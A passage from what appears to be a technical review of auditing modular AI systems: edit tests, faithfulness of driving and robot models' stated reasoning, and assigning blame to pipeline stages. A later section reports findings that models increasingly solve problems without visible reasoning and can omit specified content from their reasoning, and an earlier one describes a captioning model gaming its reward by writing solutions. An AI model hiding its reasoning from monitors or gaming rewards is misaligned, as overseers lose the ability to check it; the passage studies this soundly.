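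The two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections either. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The conditions describe where information sits, but not how the deciding network reacts when part of its input changes. That network may have learned to rely on particular combinations of estimates, including their errors, and unlabelled numbers. Correcting only one estimate can then produce a combination that never occurred in training.

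Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss did well once every concept was correct, but in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the error cut this to 51.4%. The harm was usually slight, and the penalty reduced its average peak by 92.6%. Accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. These partial corrections are the relevant case for an auditor, because an edit test changes only one or two entries.

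### Short answers in plain text

VISTA limits what the reasoner receives more tightly than the other systems compared here. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, built it to answer questions about everyday photographs. Its sensor is a vision model, and its reasoner is a language model that never receives the image. The reasoner can send up to 24 queries. Apart from one optional overview of the scene, the sensor answers only queries about existence, basic properties, spatial relations, simple activities, written text or counts, and rejects any that need interpretation. It receives each query without the original question, which keeps that question from influencing its answers.

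One question was whether the men in a photograph were assembling parts of a building. An end-to-end model answered yes, apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and correctly answered no.

VISTA passes the swap test by construction. Leakage is also less likely than in a jointly trained system, because Ye and colleagues trained only the reasoner and left the sensor unchanged. The reasoner could still have learned to exploit that sensor's phrasing. When Ye and colleagues substituted a vision model not used in training, the trained reasoner scored 43.9% on SpuriVerse, a benchmark of misleading visual cues, compared with 37.7% for an untrained one. Most of what the reasoner had learned evidently carried over to the new sensor.

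The design also lets an auditor limit how much information the replies can carry. If every reply were "yes", "no" or a rejection, 24 replies could carry at most $24\log_2 3 \approx 38$ bits. Ye and colleagues use the same kind of limit to bound the gap between a model's average error on training examples and on new ones. With $T$ replies, each drawn from $|\Sigma|$ possibilities, the bound is $\sqrt{2T\log|\Sigma|}$. This is too loose to be useful, because a single three-way reply gives a bound of 1.48 and the error they measure can't exceed 1.

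The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL as the vision model. The end-to-end column shows the best version of the same model that Ye and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | End-to-end | VISTA | VISTA, sensor answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpuriVerse (misleading cues) | 47.4% | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SeedBench (ordinary scenes) | 78.0% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| MMVP (hard visual details) | 53.3% | 50.0% | not reported |

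The rejection rule lowers the score by 0.9 points on ordinary scenes and raises it by 2.4 where the scene is misleading. With Llama 3.2 as the vision model, VISTA beat the end-to-end versions on all three benchmarks. The loss on ordinary scenes is small, but these results apply to questions that break down into simple facts, which is why Ye and colleagues left out charts and scientific figures. The trained reasoner also needed about seven rounds per question, which might suit a robot deciding whether to cross but not one that has to brake. Human reviewers would have rejected about one in seven of the queries that the sensor accepted.

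VISTA also shows why a failed edit test does not prove that the reasoner bypassed the record. In one case, the sensor repeatedly counted two people in a picture by mistaking sculptures for people. The reasoner queried the sensor about what else was in the image, detected the inconsistency and overrode the count. An auditor who edited only the count might see no change in the answer and suspect that the reasoner was getting unrecorded information from the image, even though it was relying on other entries in the record.

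### When the record contains the answer

A system can satisfy the definition of dependence and still give an auditor little useful information. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen et al., 2025) presents RAPID, which answers mathematics and science questions that include pictures. A vision model describes the picture, and a text-only language model does the reasoning. Before any extra training, RAPID did best when the language model received both a caption and the vision model's tentative answer, scoring about 7 points higher than the vision model alone.

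The reasoner is instructed to repeat the tentative answer unless it has enough evidence that the answer is wrong. RAPID passes the swap test because its reasoner receives only text, but part of that text is a conclusion that another model drew from the image. If the robot's line ended with "suggest: wait", an auditor could delete the pedestrian from the line and the robot might still wait. The auditor would then have to find out why the perception stage suggested waiting, which is as hard as explaining an end-to-end policy.

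Training made the problem worse when Gou and colleagues rewarded the vision model for captions that led the reasoner to the right answer. The model began writing solutions instead of captions. They added a penalty for outputs with no caption, which kept the share of valid captions above 95% for the first 150 training steps. In a manual check of 400 outputs, 19 were still invalid, including five that the automatic filter had missed. One invalid output contained a calculation of a circle's circumference (25.12 cm), introduced as a description of the image and called a description again at the end.

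A stricter penalty, applied to any trace of a solution, lowered average accuracy from 53.2% to 51.1%. Gou and colleagues explain that a good caption sometimes has to contain the answer. If the question is what time a clock shows, for example, "the hands point to 3:15" both describes the image and answers the question. The size of the drop is uncertain because they list the same seven benchmark scores for two other training runs, and at least one of the entries is probably a copying error.

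Passing everything through text reduces performance more. Two end-to-end models built on the same language model as RAPID's reasoner averaged 58.6% and 60.3%, compared with 53.2% for RAPID, though they took roughly a thousand times as much computation to train.

### Readable objects beside learned numbers

One part of Waymo's hybrid system fuses camera, lidar and radar data into readable objects, semantic labels and embeddings. The embeddings are learned features represented as long lists of numbers, and Waymo calls them a "rich interface" between the parts of its model. A second part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the cameras. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

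Waymo says it uses the objects, their attributes and the road elements to validate the car's behaviour while it drives, run simulations and grade performance. It doesn't claim that the path depends on them alone. In Waymo's own example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The vision-language model can send a signal that makes the car turn around, while the object list might show only open lanes. The object list would fail a swap test by design. How badly it would fail is unknown, because Waymo's account includes no results from editing the list while holding the embeddings fixed, and no figure for how much worse the cars would drive without the embeddings.

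Some VLAs go further and turn the evidence itself into learned vectors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualThink-VLA*, give a robot policy up to four channels of evidence: object locations, edges, motion and spatial relations. The action is

$$a_t = f(x_t, q, S_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the camera image, $q$ the instruction and $S_t$ the evidence vectors. A log can show that the robot consulted the motion channel, but not what the channel contained. Since the policy also receives the image, a swap test has little chance of passing. With no extra evidence at all, the policy already succeeded on 75.6% of tasks on average.

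Gao and colleagues report what readability would cost:

| Extra evidence | Average success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 0.34 s |
| Text | 87.2% | 1.43 s |
| Learned vectors | 90.1% | 0.40 s |

Text gives up 2.9 points of success, but the extra second per step is the bigger obstacle for a moving machine.

They also removed channels one at a time, and success fell each time. This shows that the policy uses the channels, but not that it uses them for what their names suggest. To show that, someone would have to edit the record, for example by shifting an object 10 centimetres to the left, while leaving the image alone, and see whether the gripper followed. Researchers have run similar tests on VLAs by overwriting their written reasoning.

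An auditor can run an edit test even on a network that keeps no readable record. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes, small models that extract predictions from a network's internal numbers. The researchers altered each driving model's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go, then checked whether its plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for a second and 40 of 64 for a third. One model adjusted its route and slowed down fairly reliably but was less reliable when the new prediction called for speeding up. In the remaining cases, nearly 40%, the plan may not have needed to change, or the model may not have used the prediction. An auditor editing a pipeline's object list would face the same ambiguity but could read the entry before changing it.

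## Whether the stated reasoning produced the action

Many systems write a few sentences of reasoning between reading the evidence and acting. Those sentences explain the action only if they are faithful, meaning that the reasoning they state produced the action, though people tend to take them as the explanation anyway. Researchers can check faithfulness with a version of the edit test that changes the reasoning instead of the evidence.

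### Useful, consistent and causal reasoning

Suppose the delivery robot writes "The signal is red, so I will wait" and then waits. Its reasoning is useful if writing such sentences improves the robot's performance, and consistent if the action matches the text. The reasoning is faithful only if it is causal, meaning that the robot waits because of the sentence and a different sentence would have led to a different action.

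Stated reasoning can be useful and consistent with a robot's actions without causing them. Suppose engineers train a robot to write a sentence about the signal at every crossing, and it starts to handle more crossings correctly. Learning to write about signals may have taught the network to pick them out of the camera image, and the stage that drives the wheels can use that information without relying on the sentence. The robot also waits whenever it writes "wait", because the same image shapes both the sentence and the movement, so an auditor would find no contradictions in a year of its logs. But if someone replaces the sentence with "The signal is green and the road is clear, so I will go", the robot still waits, because the sentence does not control its movement.

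### Better driving without better explanations

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* looks for a link between the quality of a model's reasoning and the quality of its driving. The researchers compared two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One was trained only to imitate examples, while the other was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. An annotator looked at each image alongside both versions' written reasoning and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to an expert driver's.

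Reinforcement learning improved steering most reliably where it also improved the text. But it often improved steering where both versions' texts were equally wrong about the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the older version's text. When the two versions' texts were similar, speed and braking improved about as much whether or not the texts fitted the scene. These results weaken the assumption that a model that drives better also explains itself better, though the sample is too small to show that the text has no influence.

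### Five consistency checks

The same researchers then tried to train for better reasoning directly. Their policy writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$ before it produces a movement $a$ from the observation $o$. They check five pairs, which for the delivery robot would be:

1. **Image and description.** "Pedestrian ahead, signal red" has to match what the camera shows.
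2. **Description and justification.** "I must yield at a red signal" has to follow from the description.
3. **Justification and decision.** "Wait" has to follow from the justification.
4. **Decision and movement.** The wheels have to stay still.
5. **Justification and movement.** This catches movements that fit a vague decision but not the reason given for it.

With $R = 1$ for a consistent pair and $R = 0$ for an inconsistent one, the score is

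$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a),$$

so a single failure brings it to zero.

The paper proves that a faithful policy, one whose every step produces the next, will always score 1 given a perfect judge. But an unfaithful policy can also score 1 if it writes a flawless chain and computes the movement from the image by another route, as the robot with the overwritten sentence did.

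Whether an explanation must be consistent to be faithful depends on what counts as consistent. Suppose a robot wrote "The signal is red, so I will go" and went for exactly that reason. Its explanation would accurately report a bad rule, but a judge looking for sensible steps would fail it. An auditor who finds an inconsistency has therefore found a fault, but can't yet tell whether it lies in the explanation or in the rule.

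To turn the checks into a training reward, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label pairs as consistent or inconsistent, then trained a small model called Pinocchio to reproduce those labels. They then compared several ways of training the same driving policy on American scenes, testing each on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training reward | Passes all five checks | Average path error (lower is better) |
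|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Path error | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| A judge's comparison with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Path error and the five checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Training on the checks beat the best existing method by about 4 percentage points and training on path error alone by 18, with slightly lower accuracy. Nearly two in five chains still failed. The gain over the existing method came from the checks that involve movement. The new policy did worse at matching the description to the image, at 69.2% against 76.9%. The policy had trained on rewards modelled on Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also graded the test. In a trial on 100 chains, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check.

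The researchers also painted hazards into 66 scenes, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, and counted how often the text and the path both responded and agreed with each other. The new policy managed this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, so the paper's claimed 1.6-fold improvement is a difference between about five scenes and three. When scored separately, the new policy's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its text in 18.2%. In at least nine scenes, the path responded to the hazard and the text did not, so something other than the stated reasoning must have produced the response.

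### Rewriting a driving model's reasoning

Intervening on the text gives more direct evidence. *VLADriveBench* compares ORION, a driving model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans, with two versions of Alpamayo. ORION's stated reasoning appears more faithful, since its actions agreed with its stated intentions 74% to 100% of the time across scenarios and distances. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement rate fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because it kept writing that it should brake after it had already slowed to a crawl.

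The researchers then took reasoning that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The planned path became shorter at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, it became shorter at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but through a learned quirk unrelated to the text's meaning. Its words and actions agree because both depend on the same images.

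Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning text. Text about a pedestrian shortened its planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. The researchers then placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted "road is clear" into the reasoning. The car had stopped every time when using its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo had never trained on the simulator's images and may have relied on the text more than usual.

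The crashes show a trade-off. Text can explain what a car did only if it controls the car, but then a wrong sentence can make the car hit someone. A car that ignores its text avoids that risk.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar edits on recordings of real driving. Any change of wording can jolt a network a little, so they measured

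$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d$ is the average distance the planned path moves. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved its path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the edit had 19.5% of that effect. This was the largest effect of any change in meaning across the four models. Blank cameras are an extreme comparison, though, and a car that discounts a sentence contradicted by the view ahead is doing something sensible.

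For ORION and another driving model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning of the reasoning text had on average only 3.3% of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.7%. Yet AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance, although some of its stated moves were slight nudges and the measure is based only on which side the path ends on. An auditor who relied on logs would trust AutoVLA's explanations and reject Alpamayo's, but the edits suggest that Alpamayo's text has more influence on the car's path.

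Whether the stated reasoning produced the action can also vary between versions of one model. In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as the earlier Alpamayo R1.

### Correcting a robot's reasoning

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot given the wrong instruction could still do the right task if its reasoning was correct. The test used DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Every ten steps, the model writes a passage of reasoning, then produces movements from that passage, the camera images and the instruction.

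The edit replaces each object's name with another's, so "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers applied it to the instruction, the reasoning, both or neither, and ran 600 episodes of each kind across ten tasks. To pair a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, they gave the policy the right instruction and the current image, kept the reasoning it wrote, and discarded the movements.

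| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct, inserted from outside | 59.3% |

The content of the reasoning text clearly influenced what the arm did. Inserting the correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of lost success. All ten tasks improved, with gains from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove. Corrupting the reasoning while keeping the instruction correct lowered success by 20.8 points.

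The stated reasoning wasn't the only influence on the action. Success with the inserted reasoning was still 38.0 points below the clean runs, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15. The wrong instruction may still have affected the arm's movements, or the conflict between the instruction and the inserted reasoning may itself have reduced success. The insertion method also doubled the markers around the reasoning, which could have changed the size of the effect but can't explain the rescue itself, because markers carry no information about the goal.

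The result applies to tasks where language alone sets the goal. All ten of these tasks take place in the same scene with the same objects, so the image fits all of them equally well. When the instruction is wrong, the right goal appears only in the inserted reasoning. In three other groups of tasks, the scene or the training reveals more about the goal. Every task in one group involves putting a bowl on a plate, and language only specifies which of two bowls. In another group, nearly every scene has just one task. In an earlier run, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points where language alone sets the goal, and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points in the other groups.

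The delivery robot's choice between two front doors resembles the tasks in which text mattered, but its decision to stop for a pedestrian does not, because the camera shows the pedestrian. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the safety decisions that an auditor cares about most.

A second study of DeepThinkVLA, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect from replacing the policy's reasoning while leaving the instruction correct. In a test of 100 episodes, success was 86% with the policy's own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These results only partly conflict with those of Trinh and colleagues, whose swap lowered success by about 8 points averaged over all four groups of tasks. A test on 100 episodes can easily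 miss an effect of that size. Some disagreement remains because altering object names in Karnik and colleagues' test raised success by 1 point, with a margin of error that rules out a loss of more than about 5 points.

Other policies follow their stated reasoning almost completely. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the policy GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never carried out the task in the instruction. A result for one policy therefore may not hold for another.

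### Comparing the plan with the action at runtime

If text and action can come apart, engineers can check them against each other while the robot works. SEAL, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, developed for simulated robot arms, does this before anything moves:

1. The policy writes a plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts how each one would end.
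4. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks, one version of the policy wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan, such as reaching for the cream cheese instead of the soup. The check addresses this mismatch, and with SEAL, success on those tasks reached 94% to 97%. On new combinations of familiar skills, SEAL beat earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points above the next-best method.

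With SEAL, the plan also helps determine the robot's actions, even if it had no effect on them inside the network. If the plan named the butter, the filter would reject the sequences that pick up the soup. But the filter checks only outcomes. For the delivery robot, such a filter would confirm that "wait" leaves the robot on the kerb without testing whether the red signal influenced the choice to wait.

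The predictions in these experiments came from copies of the simulator, so they were as accurate as predictions can be. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, whose errors could let a bad sequence through. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly when something blocks the view or the gripper's contact with an object is hard to see. If none of the ten sequences fits the plan, the check cannot select a good one. The list of rejected sequences might be the check's most useful output for an auditor, because it shows how often the policy's movements would have contradicted its own plan.

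Karnik and colleagues built TRUST, a system that checks the reasoning against the scene. It uses the camera images and the words written so far to estimate the probability that the finished text will be correct. When the estimate drops too low, TRUST steers the next word towards better-rated options. On Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%, according to an AI judge. In 300 difficult simulated clips, it cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, the fall from 16.2% to 15.3% was not statistically significant.

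On DeepThinkVLA, TRUST raised the share of correct statements about whether the hand was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Karnik and colleagues then compared the policy's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its fingers did next. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1% they barely moved, which may not indicate a mismatch, since the arm could still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of one. A monitor that read only the corrected text would have reported a large improvement even though the robot did not succeed more often.

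### A reasoner that receives only text

In most of these systems, the stage that produces the action also sees the camera image. A text-only reasoner doesn't, so some of the findings don't apply to it. It has no image that could override the sentence "road is clear", and no camera input to blank for comparison. It also probably wouldn't respond to shuffled words as ORION does, because ORION compresses its text into a learned numerical token before planning, whereas a language model that outputs "wait" works from the words themselves.

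The stated reasoning can still be consistent with the action without causing it, because the record can influence the action directly, as the image could. For example, a reasoner might receive "pedestrian, 12 m; signal red", write "The signal is red, so I will wait" and then output "wait". The record is still part of its input when it chooses that word, so the pedestrian entry could cause the decision even though the stated reason is the signal. The five checks still can't detect this. In the closest parallel, an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, two conflicting texts both affected the outcome.

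Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to complete the task. Trinh and colleagues cite research on language models which found that if a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the computation has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. That protection is weakening. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

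OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to leave the content out, the tests don't show how often they do this unprompted.

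AISI did not test robots, but its work raises a concern about them. Deciding from a one-line record whether to cross a road is far easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a reasoner built on such a model could choose "wait" before writing anything. Its explanation would be a single sentence, so short that it could easily leave something out.

Some robot designers are giving up written reasoning. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because one sentence has to cover many separate actions. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers that it never converts into text, so an auditor has no stated reasoning to check. On two real robots, it raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over a leading policy.

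With a text-only reasoner, an auditor can find the cause of a decision without trusting the explanation. Suppose the reasoner's input lists a red signal and a pedestrian, and the robot logs "waiting because the signal is red". The auditor can rerun the reasoner twice, first changing only the signal to green, then removing only the pedestrian. If the robot waits in the first case and goes in the second, the pedestrian made it wait and the stated reason was false. If it waits in both, either the signal or the pedestrian would have been enough to make it wait. If the language model chooses partly at random, the auditor has to run each version several times, but each edit takes seconds. The same experiment on camera images takes much more work. To remove 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's view, Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 outlines across video frames from as many as four cameras, which people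 checked and corrected by hand.

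## Tracing a failure to one stage

An auditor can edit one entry at a time to find out why a text-only reasoner chose an action. The fourth premise is that an investigator can name the stage responsible when the whole system fails, which is a stronger claim. Many failures happen only when more than one stage goes wrong, and for those failures the investigator needs a rule for assigning blame, even though every stage leaves an output to check.

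### Two rules of blame

Under a first-fault rule, the investigator blames the earliest stage whose output was unusable. If the delivery robot rolled out in front of a pedestrian who isn't in its log, the investigator blames perception, whatever the reasoner did next. Under a repair rule, the investigator replaces one stage's output with a correct one, reruns the later stages, and blames the repaired stage if the failure disappears. The first-fault rule requires only the logs and knowledge of what was actually in the scene, while the repair rule also requires a working copy of the system.

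The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings. Let $p$ be the share in which the evidence is right, $r$ the reasoner's success rate when the evidence is right, and $w$ its success rate when the evidence is wrong. The number of failures is

$$F = 1000\,[\,p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-w)\,].$$

The evidence is right in 900 of the 1,000 crossings, and the reasoner succeeds in 855 of those. It also succeeds in 30 of the 100 crossings where the evidence is wrong, by luck or because the error didn't matter. So $p = 0.9$, $r = 0.95$ and $w = 0.3$, and there are $45 + 70 = 115$ failures. An investigator who follows the first-fault rule attributes 70 of them to perception and 45 to reasoning.

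If the robot had perfect perception and its reasoner were still right 95% of the time, it would fail 50 times. That repair would remove 65 failures rather than 70, because correct evidence would turn about 66 or 67 of the 70 failures into successes but also turn one or two of the 30 lucky successes into failures.

Alternatively, developers could leave perception alone and make the reasoner more cautious, so that it waits when a detection looks doubtful. If the reasoner then succeeds in 80 of the 100 crossings with wrong evidence, and does as well as before in the rest, this change removes 50 failures.

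| Change | Failures left | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | – |
| Perfect perception | 50 | 65 |
| More cautious reasoner | 65 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 65 |

The two changes together prevent 65 failures, although their separate gains add up to 115, the total number of failures. The gains overlap because both changes affect the same 100 crossings, and caution about wrong evidence doesn't help once the evidence is never wrong. At least 50 of the failures attributed to perception are therefore also failures that a better reasoner could have prevented. A report that "perception caused 61% of failures" (70 of 115) is accurate under the first-fault rule, but a regulator can't tell from it which stage the developer should have fixed.

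The repair rule is also incomplete, because it doesn't define correct reasoning about wrong evidence. If the correct output is the action that suits the real street, repairing the reasoner removes all 115 failures, so they are all attributed to the last stage. If the correct output is the action that suits the record, the repair removes the 45 failures that followed correct evidence and may leave most of the others.

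### Repairing a captioning system by hand

The most thorough repair test comes from outside robotics. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three stages:

1. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model turns those words into the 500 likeliest captions, without access to the image.
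3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks one.

Paid online workers first judged the system's captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Other workers then corrected each stage's output by hand. They added missing objects and activities to the detector's word list and removed wrong ones, struck out the language model's captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Nushi and colleagues fed each correction back into the running system and had workers judge the new captions.

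| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more. They had misjudged which stage limited performance, even though they could read everything that passed between the stages.

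The reranker leads partly because it acts last. A correction there goes straight into the final caption, and a worker who picks a good caption from ten can make up for mistakes in the earlier stages. But for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten.

Some failures came from more than one stage. In one case, the system mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call such stages entangled, and conclude that nobody can separate their contributions to the error by looking at the outputs. The first-fault rule would attribute this error to the detector, even though its score had indicated uncertainty and the two later stages had not accounted for it.

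Other repairs made the output worse. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, wrote about a person instead. Overall, correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, higher than the 68.0% for correcting both. The language model sometimes misused a correct activity, producing phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

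An investigator therefore can't rule out a stage just because the failure persists after they repair it. The detector was wrong about the computer, yet the caption got worse when workers corrected the error. A later stage may have adapted to an earlier stage's usual mistakes, so that correcting one makes the final output worse, as correcting one concept could in a concept bottleneck model.

After repairs to all three stages, 13.1% of captions were still unsatisfactory. One photograph showed a guitar, but the 1,000-word vocabulary didn't include "guitar", so no correction could get the word into the caption. This fault is in the format that connects the stages, like the missing field for a police officer in the delivery robot's log.

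The exercise cost $1,850, which an outside auditor could afford. It was possible because an ordinary person could read and rewrite each stage's output. Nushi and colleagues make this a condition of the method, and it is the best argument in this area for a pipeline. A worker can correct a list by deleting "computer" from it, but nobody can write by hand the feature map that a network should have produced.

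### When builders assign the blame

Researchers often sort robot failures by module without making any repairs. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline of the same name, assembled from existing models, for picking up and placing objects on a table. Its perception stage takes one pair of images, estimates depth, proposes grasps, and uses a vision-language model to name the objects and turn the instruction into a goal. A planner then works out the full sequence of movements, and the arm carries it out without using new images.

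TiPToP performs well for a system that people can inspect. It succeeded in 98 of 165 trials, against 55 of 165 for π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. The VLA did slightly better on the simplest tasks (27 of 40 against 22) and much worse on those with several steps (6 of 40 against 23). TiPToP's lead was larger on eight scenes that its developers ran on their own robot (28 of 40 against 9) than on 15 different scenes that a team at another university ran (42 of 75 against 27). Members of that team are also among the paper's authors.

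In a separate set of 173 trials on their own robot, Shen and colleagues counted 55 failures and assigned each one to a cause:

- **Grasping (31):** the gripper missed the object or lost hold of it.
- **Object shape (13):** the system's model of an object was too large or too small, so the arm hit something.
- **Vision-language model (6):** it misidentified an object or put the box in the wrong place.
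- **Planner (5):** it found no workable plan in the time allowed.

The system's builders assigned the causes of failure themselves. The paper's main text refers to a "root cause" for each failure, but gives no rule for cases with two causes and reports no rerun with a corrected module. This matters most for grasping, the largest group, to which Shen and colleagues attribute 31 failures. They write that the robot could have recovered from many of these by trying again, but it can't because it never takes a second look. Under the first-fault rule, the bad grasp is the cause. But an execution stage that checked its grip would remove many of the same failures, much as the cautious reasoner does in the worked example.

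A repair test was possible for the 13 shape errors. By default, TiPToP wraps each object in the smallest convex shape that contains the points it can see, which fills in the hollow side of a banana. In one simulated scene, it failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while the VLA succeeded in nine. TiPToP also has a slower mode that reconstructs full shapes. Rerunning the 13 failures in that mode would have shown how many the crude shapes had caused.

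Shen and colleagues present this kind of tracing as a key advantage over end-to-end policies. They describe the VLA's failures by behaviour, such as hovering over an object and repeatedly grasping at it, rather than by stage. Descriptions of behaviour are less useful to an engineer looking for a part to replace. But nobody tested the stage labels, so it is hard to say how much more an auditor learns from them.

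The robot in *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) plans with generated video. A vision-language model proposes an action, a video generator produces clips of a human hand doing it, and a checker picks the most plausible clip. Further modules estimate depth in the clip, track the object through it, and convert the object's motion into movements for the arm. Fu and colleagues saved these intermediate outputs and attributed each failed action to the first stage "whose output cannot be reliably consumed by the next stage". If distorted depth led to a useless object track, for example, they blamed depth estimation.

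In the reported 30 trials of three tasks, object tracking failed most often, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%, calibrating the hand's position at 6.7%, and choosing and carrying out grasps at 5.9%. Selecting the video and checking the result each failed 1.2% of the time. These figures suggest that the system's weakness is geometry rather than planning.

Where failures were traced depended partly on how the stages were defined, though. Fu and colleagues counted a failure of video generation only if every clip in a batch was physically impossible, and by that standard it never failed. On a harder assembly task outside this count, only 17 of 64 clips were feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. An investigator who treated the generator and the checker as separate stages would have found many bad outputs from the generator, most of which the checker presumably caught. Whether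 an output can be "reliably consumed" also depends on the next stage. A tracker that could cope with distorted depth could use the same depth estimate, and the failure would no longer be attributed to depth estimation.

NovaPlan also shows that a module's failure rate can differ greatly from its effect on the task. When the object track looks wrong, the robot follows the imagined hand instead, so tracking could fail often even though the robot completed 76.7% of its tasks. Without this fallback, it completed 46.7%. The comparison shows that the fallback is valuable, but finding out how many failures tracking had caused would require a repair test, in which the robot is given the object's true path to see how much better it does. Fu and colleagues instead replaced modules with simpler ones to see how much worse it did.

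### Agreement between reviewers

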